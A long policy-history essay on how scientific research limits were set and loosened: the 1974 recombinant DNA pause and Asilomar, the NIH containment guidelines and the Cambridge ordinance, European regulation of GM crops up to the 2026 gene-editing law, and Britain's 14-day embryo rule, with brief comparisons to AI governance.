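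Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the viral DNA would multiply in the bacterium *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the *E. coli* experiment. By 1974 other laboratories had made toad genes work in *E. coli*, and more were planning to try DNA from other animals and viruses.

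### The letter and the pause

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

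Scientists were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Either was enough, so biologists could meet the condition through engineering, without first agreeing how dangerous the molecules were. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which in effect gave the pause a review date.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. Roy Curtiss, of the University of Alabama, publicly pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was unhappy because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter calling for the pause, which made it seem to ban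 research he had been doing for years.

### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say over the guest list. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, of Cambridge, England, argued for biological containment, which means using bacteria and carriers of foreign DNA that are too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor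 might end up making the rules. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time of the guidelines, thought the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, participants agreed that most work should resume with containment that matched the estimated risk. Precautions would be strict at first and change as evidence came in. Some experiments would still have to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. The agreement relied heavily on weakened bacteria that biologists had not yet perfected, so in practice the pause on many experiments lasted until those bacteria were available.

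### The guidelines of 1976

NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into rules in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) explains that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had to meet set levels of physical and biological containment.

The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, and P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward so germs would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

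The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 combined an approved carrier for the foreign DNA with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the strain or the carrier until a gene on the carrier had at most a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, NIH had certified three EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

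For "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist inserts a random mixture of fragments from an organism's DNA, the main requirements were:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

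Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain genes that work in people or hidden viruses that infect them. DNA from plants and cold-blooded animals moved up to P3 with EK2 if the species made dangerous toxins.

The rules allowed weaker containment for researchers who found out more about what they were handling. A biologist who put a random mixture of chicken DNA fragments into K-12 (a shotgun experiment) needed P3 and EK2. If she first purified the gene until it made up at least 99% of the sample, and showed that it was harmless, she could go down one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. She could also run the shotgun experiment under P3 and EK2, pick out the bacteria with the gene she wanted, and study them thoroughly. Once she had shown they carried nothing harmful, she could continue at P2 with EK1.

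Six kinds of experiment remained banned, including work with the genes for botulinum toxin, any release of modified organisms into the environment, and cultures of more than 10 litres that made harmful products. NIH could allow exceptions to the volume limit.

The guidelines originally bound only research that NIH funded, and other federal agencies later adopted them for their own grants, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They were never a statute, but a scientist who ignored them risked losing funding. In one of several test cases that Cook-Deegan discusses in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a team at the University of California, San Francisco learned in March 1977 that it had cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier with only provisional approval. The team destroyed the clones and started again with a certified carrier.

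### A city makes up its own mind

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, but some of its biologists, including George Wald, objected. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments on 7 July 1976, the day the NIH guidelines appeared in the Federal Register. Later accounts describe a six-month halt, but with extensions it lasted seven months. Less hazardous experiments could continue throughout.

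The council also asked for a review board. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, wrote that he had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find any without fixed views. He chose local residents instead, including a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a physician and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, and they ran the inquiry much like a jury.

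The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report from February 1977, said the board had concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits. The board still unanimously recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition, tried to extend the halt by 90 days and got 30. In February 1977 the council passed the new rules 9–0, with Vellucci in favour.

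The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines local law for everybody, including private companies. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Every P3 experiment needed at least EK2, so a biologist in Cambridge could not use the P3 and EK1 option for her purified chicken gene. The ordinance banned any experiment that NIH considered too hazardous for P3 with EK2. When NIH later lowered the containment it required for an experiment, a city committee still had to approve the change.

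The board kept the limit narrow even though the public was alarmed. This is encouraging, but the board was one small panel in a university town. Local regulation didn't drive the industry away. When Biogen planned a plant in Cambridge in 1980, the council revived the board to consider manufacturing (McKibben, 1980). Vellucci correctly predicted "a giant industry", and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The city's ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still requires everybody to follow the NIH guidelines as amended.

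### How the rules loosened

Congress considered making the guidelines binding on private industry. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified before Senate and House subcommittees. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that none reached the floor of either chamber because of disagreement over their provisions. New York State, Maryland and several towns passed their own laws, but elsewhere companies could choose whether to comply. Fifty-one companies had registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983, perhaps partly to keep Congress from trying again.

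Meanwhile the evidence was changing. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Other workshops examined viruses and plant diseases. NIH proposed revisions, held hearings, and in December 1978 issued new guidelines that lowered containment requirements for most experiments and exempted some altogether. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, the new guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

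Anybody could now propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published each proposal, took comments and put it to its advisory committee in an open meeting. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them. Meanwhile, outsiders gained influence. The advisory committee, originally 14 scientists, grew to 25 members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health. Each institution's safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

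The main relaxation rested more on expert judgement than on new experiments, since NIH adopted its formal plan for assessing the risks only in September 1979. Direct tests then supported the relaxation. In one, NIH scientists put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones and, as Talbot notes, nobody had demonstrated any hazard. Good containment can't fully explain the lack of demonstrated hazards, because many experiments were exempt by then.

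### Insulin from bacteria

People with diabetes had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, so making human insulin in bacteria was an obvious goal. But experiments with human DNA fell into the strictest permitted class. With no EK3 system available, scientists needed a P4 laboratory, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had banned P4 work. In September 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to Porton Down, a military research site in England. Its samples became contaminated, and it mistakenly cloned the rat insulin gene, which it had cloned before.

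That same month Genentech, a small Californian company, announced that it and its academic partners had made human insulin in *E. coli*. They had built the genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells, which avoided the strictest rules. As a private company, Genentech had no legal duty to follow the guidelines anyway.

Production required far more than 10 litres. Companies voluntarily asked NIH for permission, and NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, human growth hormone and interferon after its advisory committee reviewed the proposals. The Food and Drug Administration approved the insulin in October 1982, eight years after Berg's letter, and the drug company Eli Lilly sold it as Humulin. The rules clearly slowed the Harvard team, but it is hard to show that they made patients wait much longer.

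### Objections to Asilomar as a model

Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who had been at Asilomar, complained that same year that the participants had not explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications (quoted by the campaign site Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner made a similar point about human genetic engineering and deliberate abuse (quoted by another campaign site, GMWatch, 2025). The criticism is fair, because containment does not stop somebody who wants to release a dangerous organism. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting, so in principle governments were dealing with weapons separately. But the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. Still, a broader agenda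 might well have left the meeting with no agreement, since people who disagree about redesigning humans can agree on containment measures such as air filters.

The scientists were also regulating themselves. The activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter at Asilomar calling for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the participants never formally discussed it. NIH then had to regulate research it also wanted to promote. In the scientists' defence, they had given up experiments they badly wanted to do, and NIH later opened its process to public hearings and lay members. But excluding the public did not prevent a dispute, and Fredrickson counts half a decade of recriminations after the meeting. His account suggests that the scientists' self-restraint drew attention to the hazard, and that outsiders then wanted a say in how it was handled.

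The pause was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills for this research in 1974, most depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell, so in seven months they lost mainly time and the chance to publish first. AI companies have far more to lose by waiting, and no funding agency can discipline them as NIH could a university biologist.

The danger also turned out to be small, at least for the experiments that most people wanted to do. Nobody knows whether biologists would have held back for decades if the Falmouth workshop had found K-12 dangerous. Watson wanted to end the moratorium after seven months, before there was much new evidence either way. The case is therefore much better evidence about how to loosen a limit than about how to hold one. Later pauses on experiments with dangerous viruses are a harder test. Relaxing the limits also did not win acceptance for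 every use of the technology, and Europeans later opposed genetically modified crops.

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the meeting led to 27 separate statements, called entreaties, on themes including synthetic cells, the use of AI in biotechnology and the release of engineered organisms. Participants did not seek a single agreement like that of 1975. An entreaty needed at least 30 named participants as authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so about a tenth of those present could publish one. The entreaties are not binding. During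 the meeting, campaigners and some academics challenged its democratic legitimacy in a statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Like Science for the People in 1975, they objected to scientists regulating themselves.

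## Genetically modified crops and medicines in Europe

Europeans have used insulin from genetically modified bacteria since the early 1980s, but most reject genetically modified (GM) food. Breeders make GM crops with the same gene splicing that Berg and his colleagues paused in 1974. The first to reach Europe in bulk were soybeans with a bacterial gene that lets them survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and maize with a bacterial gene for a protein that kills insects. American farmers adopted such crops quickly, and by 2000 over half of the American soybean crop came from GM seed, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. They resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few.

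### One public, two answers

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked about biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. In 2010 interviewers described GM food as coming from plants or micro-organisms with altered genes. They gave examples, such as a plant that resists a disease or grows faster, and asked whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed. The table comes from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, by the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues.

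| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

In 2010, 27% of people across the EU supported GM food, and no country had a majority in favour. In the same survey, 64% approved of gene therapy, which treats inherited diseases by changing a patient's genes. Research on stem cells from embryos less than two weeks old had 63% approval, up from 59% in 2005. A majority (58%) also approved of putting human genes into animals such as pigs to grow organs for transplant, although in 1996 Europeans had been even more critical of this than of GM food.

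Part of the gap between medicine and food may come from the wording of the questions. People could say they approved of a medical use "as long as this is regulated by strict laws", an option the food question didn't offer. Most supporters of medical uses chose that answer, and only 11% fully approved of gene therapy without special laws.

But the gap also appears when the wording is the same. The 1999 survey asked whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Genetic tests and medicines did best, and food did worst. In 2002 people in every member state supported genetic tests for inherited diseases, while support for GM crops was lukewarm, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. Eurobarometer's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (2006) found that about six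 in ten people approved of growing GM plants to make medicines if this was tightly regulated. Supporters outnumbered opponents everywhere except Austria, so many people who would not eat GM plants apparently accepted growing them for medicine.

Some of the fear spread to medicine for a while. Approval of altering genes to make vaccines or tests had fallen significantly by 1999, although a large majority still approved, according to a news report republished by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy. General optimism about biotechnology dropped steeply between 1991 and 1999, then returned to its 1991 level by 2005. The Eurobarometer report found no sign that opposition to GM food reflected a wider disenchantment with science.

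The law distinguished less clearly between food and medicine than the public did. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with GM bacteria in Frankfurt. A court stopped the plant in 1989 because Germany had no law on genetic engineering. Parliament passed one the next year, but production didn't start until 1998. Until then, German patients could use GM insulin from abroad. European rules on GM organisms also covered clinical trials of gene therapies and of vaccines that use modified viruses. In July 2020 the EU suspended these rules for Covid-19 trials because complying with them could delay the trials.

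### From unlabelled soy to national opt-outs

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably infected people. For years the government had assured the public that British beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans from the American company Monsanto, without requiring them to be labelled.

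GM beans made up about 2% of the American soybean crop that year, but exporters mixed them with the rest and declined to separate them. Food companies put soy into bread, margarine, chocolate and thousands of other products, so from that autumn shoppers couldn't tell what contained GM soy. Europeans had just learned from BSE, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, that officials could be wrong about an invisible hazard in food.

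British supermarkets began selling purée from GM tomatoes in February 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well until the controversy over GM food grew in 1998.

In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it. After October 1998 the EU approved no more GM crops, though no law imposed this halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. By then, Unilever, Nestlé and Tesco had announced that they were removing GM ingredients from products they sold in Britain.

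The five governments' declaration thus set a condition for lifting the halt, and the EU met it. Two regulations of 2003 required a label on food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient came from a GM source. This applied even to refined oil, in which laboratories often can't detect the modified DNA, so every company in the supply chain had to pass on information about GM origin and keep records for five years. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM crops needed no label. The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a GM sweet maize.

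Meeting the condition didn't persuade people to support GM food. Support fell by almost half in the Netherlands and Germany between 2002 and 2005. Most food companies avoided the label by leaving out GM ingredients, so shoppers, who had previously been unable to refuse GM food, now found very little of it on sale.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the halt. Three years later a WTO panel found that it had unduly delayed the handling of applications, and that six countries had banned particular crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel didn't rule on whether the crops were safe. The ruling changed little on European farms. In 2009 six EU countries planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with 134 million hectares worldwide, according to the European Commission.

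A 2015 directive let each government ban GM cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that a crop was harmful. By that October, 17 countries and four regions had opted out of growing GM maize. Yet European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soy every year. Limits on growing GM crops and on eating them directly have lasted a long time, but they barely apply to animal feed, where they would cost farmers a great deal and few shoppers would notice them.

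### Why people accepted one use and refused the other

The simplest explanation is that medicines help the people who take them, whereas the early GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that the less useful people thought a use of biotechnology was, the riskier and less morally acceptable they thought it. Gaskell concluded that usefulness was a precondition for support. But the affect heuristic predicts the same pattern, so people may have seen no benefit in GM food because they already disliked it. When Gaskell and colleagues modelled support for GM food in 2010, beliefs about its safety mattered far more than beliefs about its benefits.

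In 2005, Europeans thought gene therapy was risky but also useful and morally acceptable, and they supported it. Fear of harm therefore can't be the whole explanation for public opposition. *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000) reports that people would not accept risks where they saw genuine moral difficulties or no real benefit.

The 2010 survey included a useful test of moral acceptability. Interviewers described two ways to protect apples from disease while reducing pesticide use: inserting a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, or inserting one from a wild crab apple. The gene from another species had 33% support, and the crab apple gene had 55%. Support for GM food in general was 27%, so the promise of fewer pesticides may have added a few percentage points and the source of the gene over twenty. People heard the two methods side by side, which may have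 exaggerated the difference, and the questions about them were not worded identically. Still, whether people felt that a gene belonged in an apple seems to have mattered a lot.

Distrust of regulators probably helps explain why opposition started. The European Commission report links the crisis of confidence in the 1990s to BSE, contaminated blood and other regulatory failures. But by 2010 trust in governments, the EU and the biotechnology industry had largely recovered, while support for GM food had not. If a government lets trust collapse during a scare, restoring it later may therefore not win back support for the technology.

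Choice probably mattered too, though there is less evidence for this. Diabetics know why they take insulin, can ask a doctor about it, and use a product tested in clinical trials. Nobody asked shoppers in 1996 whether they wanted GM soy, and the 2004 labels came after people had formed their opinions. The success of the tomato purée suggests that labelled food with an obvious advantage could win acceptance, but it was a single product and was on sale before the main controversy.

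### Effects outside Europe

A limit in a rich market can affect countries that had little say in it. After poor harvests in 2002, more than two million Zambians needed food aid, and the United States offered maize that included GM grain. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted such maize if it was milled first, so that farmers couldn't plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison.

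His government argued that nobody had tested GM maize on people who ate maize at nearly every meal. It also worried that GM maize would spread into local varieties and endanger exports to Europe. American officials blamed European governments and campaigners for the refusal, and the European Commission denied pressuring Zambia. Fear of losing European customers probably influenced the refusal, but the worry about diet didn't depend on Europe. The World Food Programme had to take GM maize out of Zambia while people were hungry. It found other grain and the country avoided mass famine, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people died because of the refusal.

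Exports also mattered in North America, where Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004 after Canadian and American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject it. European research influenced Kenya, whose government banned imports of GM food in 2012, soon after a French team claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later because its results were inconclusive, but the ban lasted until 2022.

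CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* reports that the European Commission warned that "unjustified fears and prejudice" about farm and food uses of biotechnology were driving companies away. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

### Safety and corporate control

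There is no good evidence that eating the GM crops now on sale has harmed anybody. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found GM foods no riskier than their conventional counterparts. They also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with rates in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. They found no sign that GM food had raised rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or food allergies, though such a comparison could miss a small effect.

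These findings are about particular crops and don't show that every modification is safe. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein could trigger reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts, so the company abandoned the beans.

GM crops have a mixed environmental record. Insect-resistant crops have often let farmers spray less insecticide. Glyphosate-tolerant crops encouraged farmers to rely on one weedkiller, and many weeds became resistant to it. In British field trials published in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer insects of some kinds than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers used on each crop, which suggests that regulators should consider both the modified trait and how farmers use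 it.

Many critics object to companies' control over seed, whether or not GM food is safe. This is a political question that feeding trials can't settle. Companies patent GM seeds and make farmers sign contracts not to save them for the next season. After a series of mergers, four companies now sell around half of the world's commercial seed, so farmers have fewer suppliers to bargain with. Small breeders may also need a competitor's permission to use a patented trait.

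Costly approval rules may have made this concentration worse, since a large company can afford years of testing more easily than a small breeder. Critics also want labels so that people can avoid GM food for religious, environmental or political reasons. Opponents reply that a compulsory label suggests a danger that scientists have not found. Both points are reasonable, and the behaviour of European supermarkets after 2004 shows that a label can do much more than inform people.

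### Regulating the process or the product

A law can regulate crops by process, according to how they were made, or by product, according to the traits of the plants. Canada is the clearest example of regulation by product. Its authorities review any plant with a sufficiently novel trait, whether it came from gene splicing or ordinary crossing. The EU's 2001 directive mainly regulates by process. It defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination.

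The directive exempts an older method called mutagenesis. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then kept the plants with useful mutations. European farmers grow sunflowers that tolerate a weedkiller because of such a mutation, and the GM rules don't apply to these sunflowers. A breeder who gave a sunflower the same tolerance by splicing in a gene would need full approval.

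Gene editing made this distinction much harder to defend. The best-known tool, CRISPR, was described in 2012. It cuts a plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often introduces a small change as it repairs the cut. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA. A French farmers' union and other groups argued that such plants belonged under the GM rules, and in July 2018 the EU Court of Justice agreed. It held that the exemption covered only mutagenesis methods with a long record of safe use, not those developed mostly since 2001.

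Gene-edited plants then faced the same slow and costly approval as other GM plants, while plants altered with radiation or chemicals faced lighter rules (Sørensen, 2026, *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques*). A breeder needed approval to change one letter of a plant's DNA on purpose, but not to cause thousands of random changes with radiation. The court had some basis for its decision, because the directive's preamble ties the exemption to a safety record, and gene editing had almost none in 2018. But the rule was hard to enforce, because laboratories often can't tell whether a small mutation came from editing or chance.

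A compute threshold for AI also regulates how a product is made, and it could become outdated in a similar way, by covering harmless models once large training runs are routine.

### The law on new genomic techniques

The EU adopted a law on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. Members of the European Parliament approved it by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The law covers new genomic techniques (NGTs), which here means targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis, the transfer of genes between plants that can already crossbreed. Transferring the crab apple gene that people viewed favourably in 2010 is an example of cisgenesis.

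The law creates two categories of plants, set out in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants whose changes are limited in number and type and could also have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules. Plants with larger or more complex changes go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and food labels, and governments may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticidal substances can't enter category 1, even if the change is small.

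The law regulates partly by the final plant and partly by the process used to make it, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as regulation by the final plant instead of the process. A plant altered with radiation needs no verification, even if it has the same mutation as a gene-edited one. *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still lack a similar route. The law narrows the old limit for the plants most like ordinary ones and leaves much of the rest of that limit in place.

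The rules compromise on choice and corporate control. Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label so that farmers can avoid them, but food made from the plants needs no label. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, though unavoidable traces of category 1 plants don't count as a violation. The organic farming association IFOAM Organics Europe and the seed conservation group Arche Noah warned that consumers would lose choice and that patents would concentrate control of the food supply. Parliament rejected amendments to curb seed patents, but applicants must disclose relevant patents, and the Commission must study how patents affect innovation and seed supply.

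The law loosens the rules after more than two decades, but it has not yet changed anything for farmers. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to settle the detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants. Until the law applies, a gene-edited potato that resists disease needs the same approval as one with a gene from a bacterium.

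## Embryo research, cloning and heritable gene editing

British law forbids keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit much easier to explain than European law on modified crops. Parliament made breaking it a criminal offence in 1990, and the law still stands. Research and fertility treatment within the limit have flourished. The limit has been both durable and narrow, but it is a weaker model than that record suggests, because for about 25 years it forbade something nobody knew how to do.

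### How the Warnock committee arrived at 14

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm outside the body. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, and an American government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit the next year. Embryologists then struggled to keep embryos alive in the laboratory, so two weeks seemed more than enough for research, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

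Britain appointed its own committee in 1982, with 16 members, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. It considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or showed how it had affected the recommendations, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

People disagreed about how much protection an embryo deserves. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, some give it the same moral status as other human beings, some regard it as a collection of cells, and many think its status grows as it develops. The gradual view fits most people's intuitions but doesn't provide a cutoff date. The committee declined to say when a person begins and asked instead how the law should treat embryos.

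*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes a meeting on 9 November 1983 at which the Warnock committee chose a biological landmark called the primitive streak. This is a band of cells that appears on about the 15th day, when the embryo starts to form separate layers of tissue. Until about then the embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. The committee set its limit just before the streak appears. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Warnock, 1984) also discussed other dates. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and a limit based only on pain could have been later than three weeks.

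The twinning argument is rather weak. A critic in BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* found it an odd reason for such an important rule, because an embryo in a research laboratory will never become anybody. Warnock had a more practical reason for wanting a number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Compute thresholds appeal to regulators for much the same reason.

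Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The majority wanted research to continue under licence and unauthorised use to be a crime, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*.

### From a near-ban to a licence

Parliament nearly banned embryo research altogether. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill that would have let doctors create an embryo only so that a particular woman could bear a child. On 15 February 1985 the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. The bill never became law because its opponents used up the time available, partly by prolonging a debate about a by-election.

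Researchers now knew they could lose. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the 14-day limit without waiting for a law. Scientists, doctors, patients and sympathetic MPs founded a campaign called Progress, whose successor publishes BioNews. Infertile couples and families with inherited diseases lobbied MPs. Some scientists began to call an embryo younger than 14 days a "pre-embryo", which opponents fairly described as an attempt to win the argument by changing the word. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported pregnancies from embryos it had tested to help families avoid inherited diseases that mainly affect boys.

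MPs then voted in 1990 by 364 to 193 to allow research. The campaign probably changed some minds, and it led MPs to think about patients as well as embryos. But only 304 MPs had voted on Powell's bill, on a Friday, compared with 557 in 1990, so many supporters of research may have stayed away the first time.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 combined a fixed limit with case-by-case licensing. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher. The HFEA can license a project only if it is satisfied that the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law. It cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Unlicensed work carries up to two years in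 prison, and crossing the limit carries up to ten.

This arrangement let permitted research and treatment expand while the limit stayed the same. The Act originally allowed embryo research mostly for purposes related to infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. In 2001 Parliament added research into other serious diseases, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells. IVF now accounts for about 3% of British births. The growth of IVF can't all be due to the Act, since IVF also spread in countries that regulated it much less, but opposition to embryo research clearly didn't stop fertility treatment in Britain.

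### The American alternative

The United States never wrote into law the 14-day limit its own board had proposed. Federal rules required an ethics board to approve any grant for IVF research, and the government let the board lapse in 1980, so there was no federal money for such work until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. A government panel then supported funding with a 14-day limit, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, but President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research. Since 1996 Congress has gone further and forbidden the federal health department to pay for any work that creates embryos for research or destroys them.

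This restriction is broader than the British one but weaker. It denies federal funding to experiments on two-day-old embryos that the HFEA would readily license, but no federal law stops a privately funded laboratory from keeping an embryo for 20 days. It has lasted for 30 years even though Congress must renew it annually. Lawmakers attach it to spending bills they have to pass anyway, and trying to remove it would mean a fight over embryos.

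The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that American scientists mostly follow the 14-day limit regardless. They depend on universities, journals and colleagues who expect it. So the limit has lasted partly because of professional habit, not only because of the threat of prison.

### An easy limit becomes a costly one

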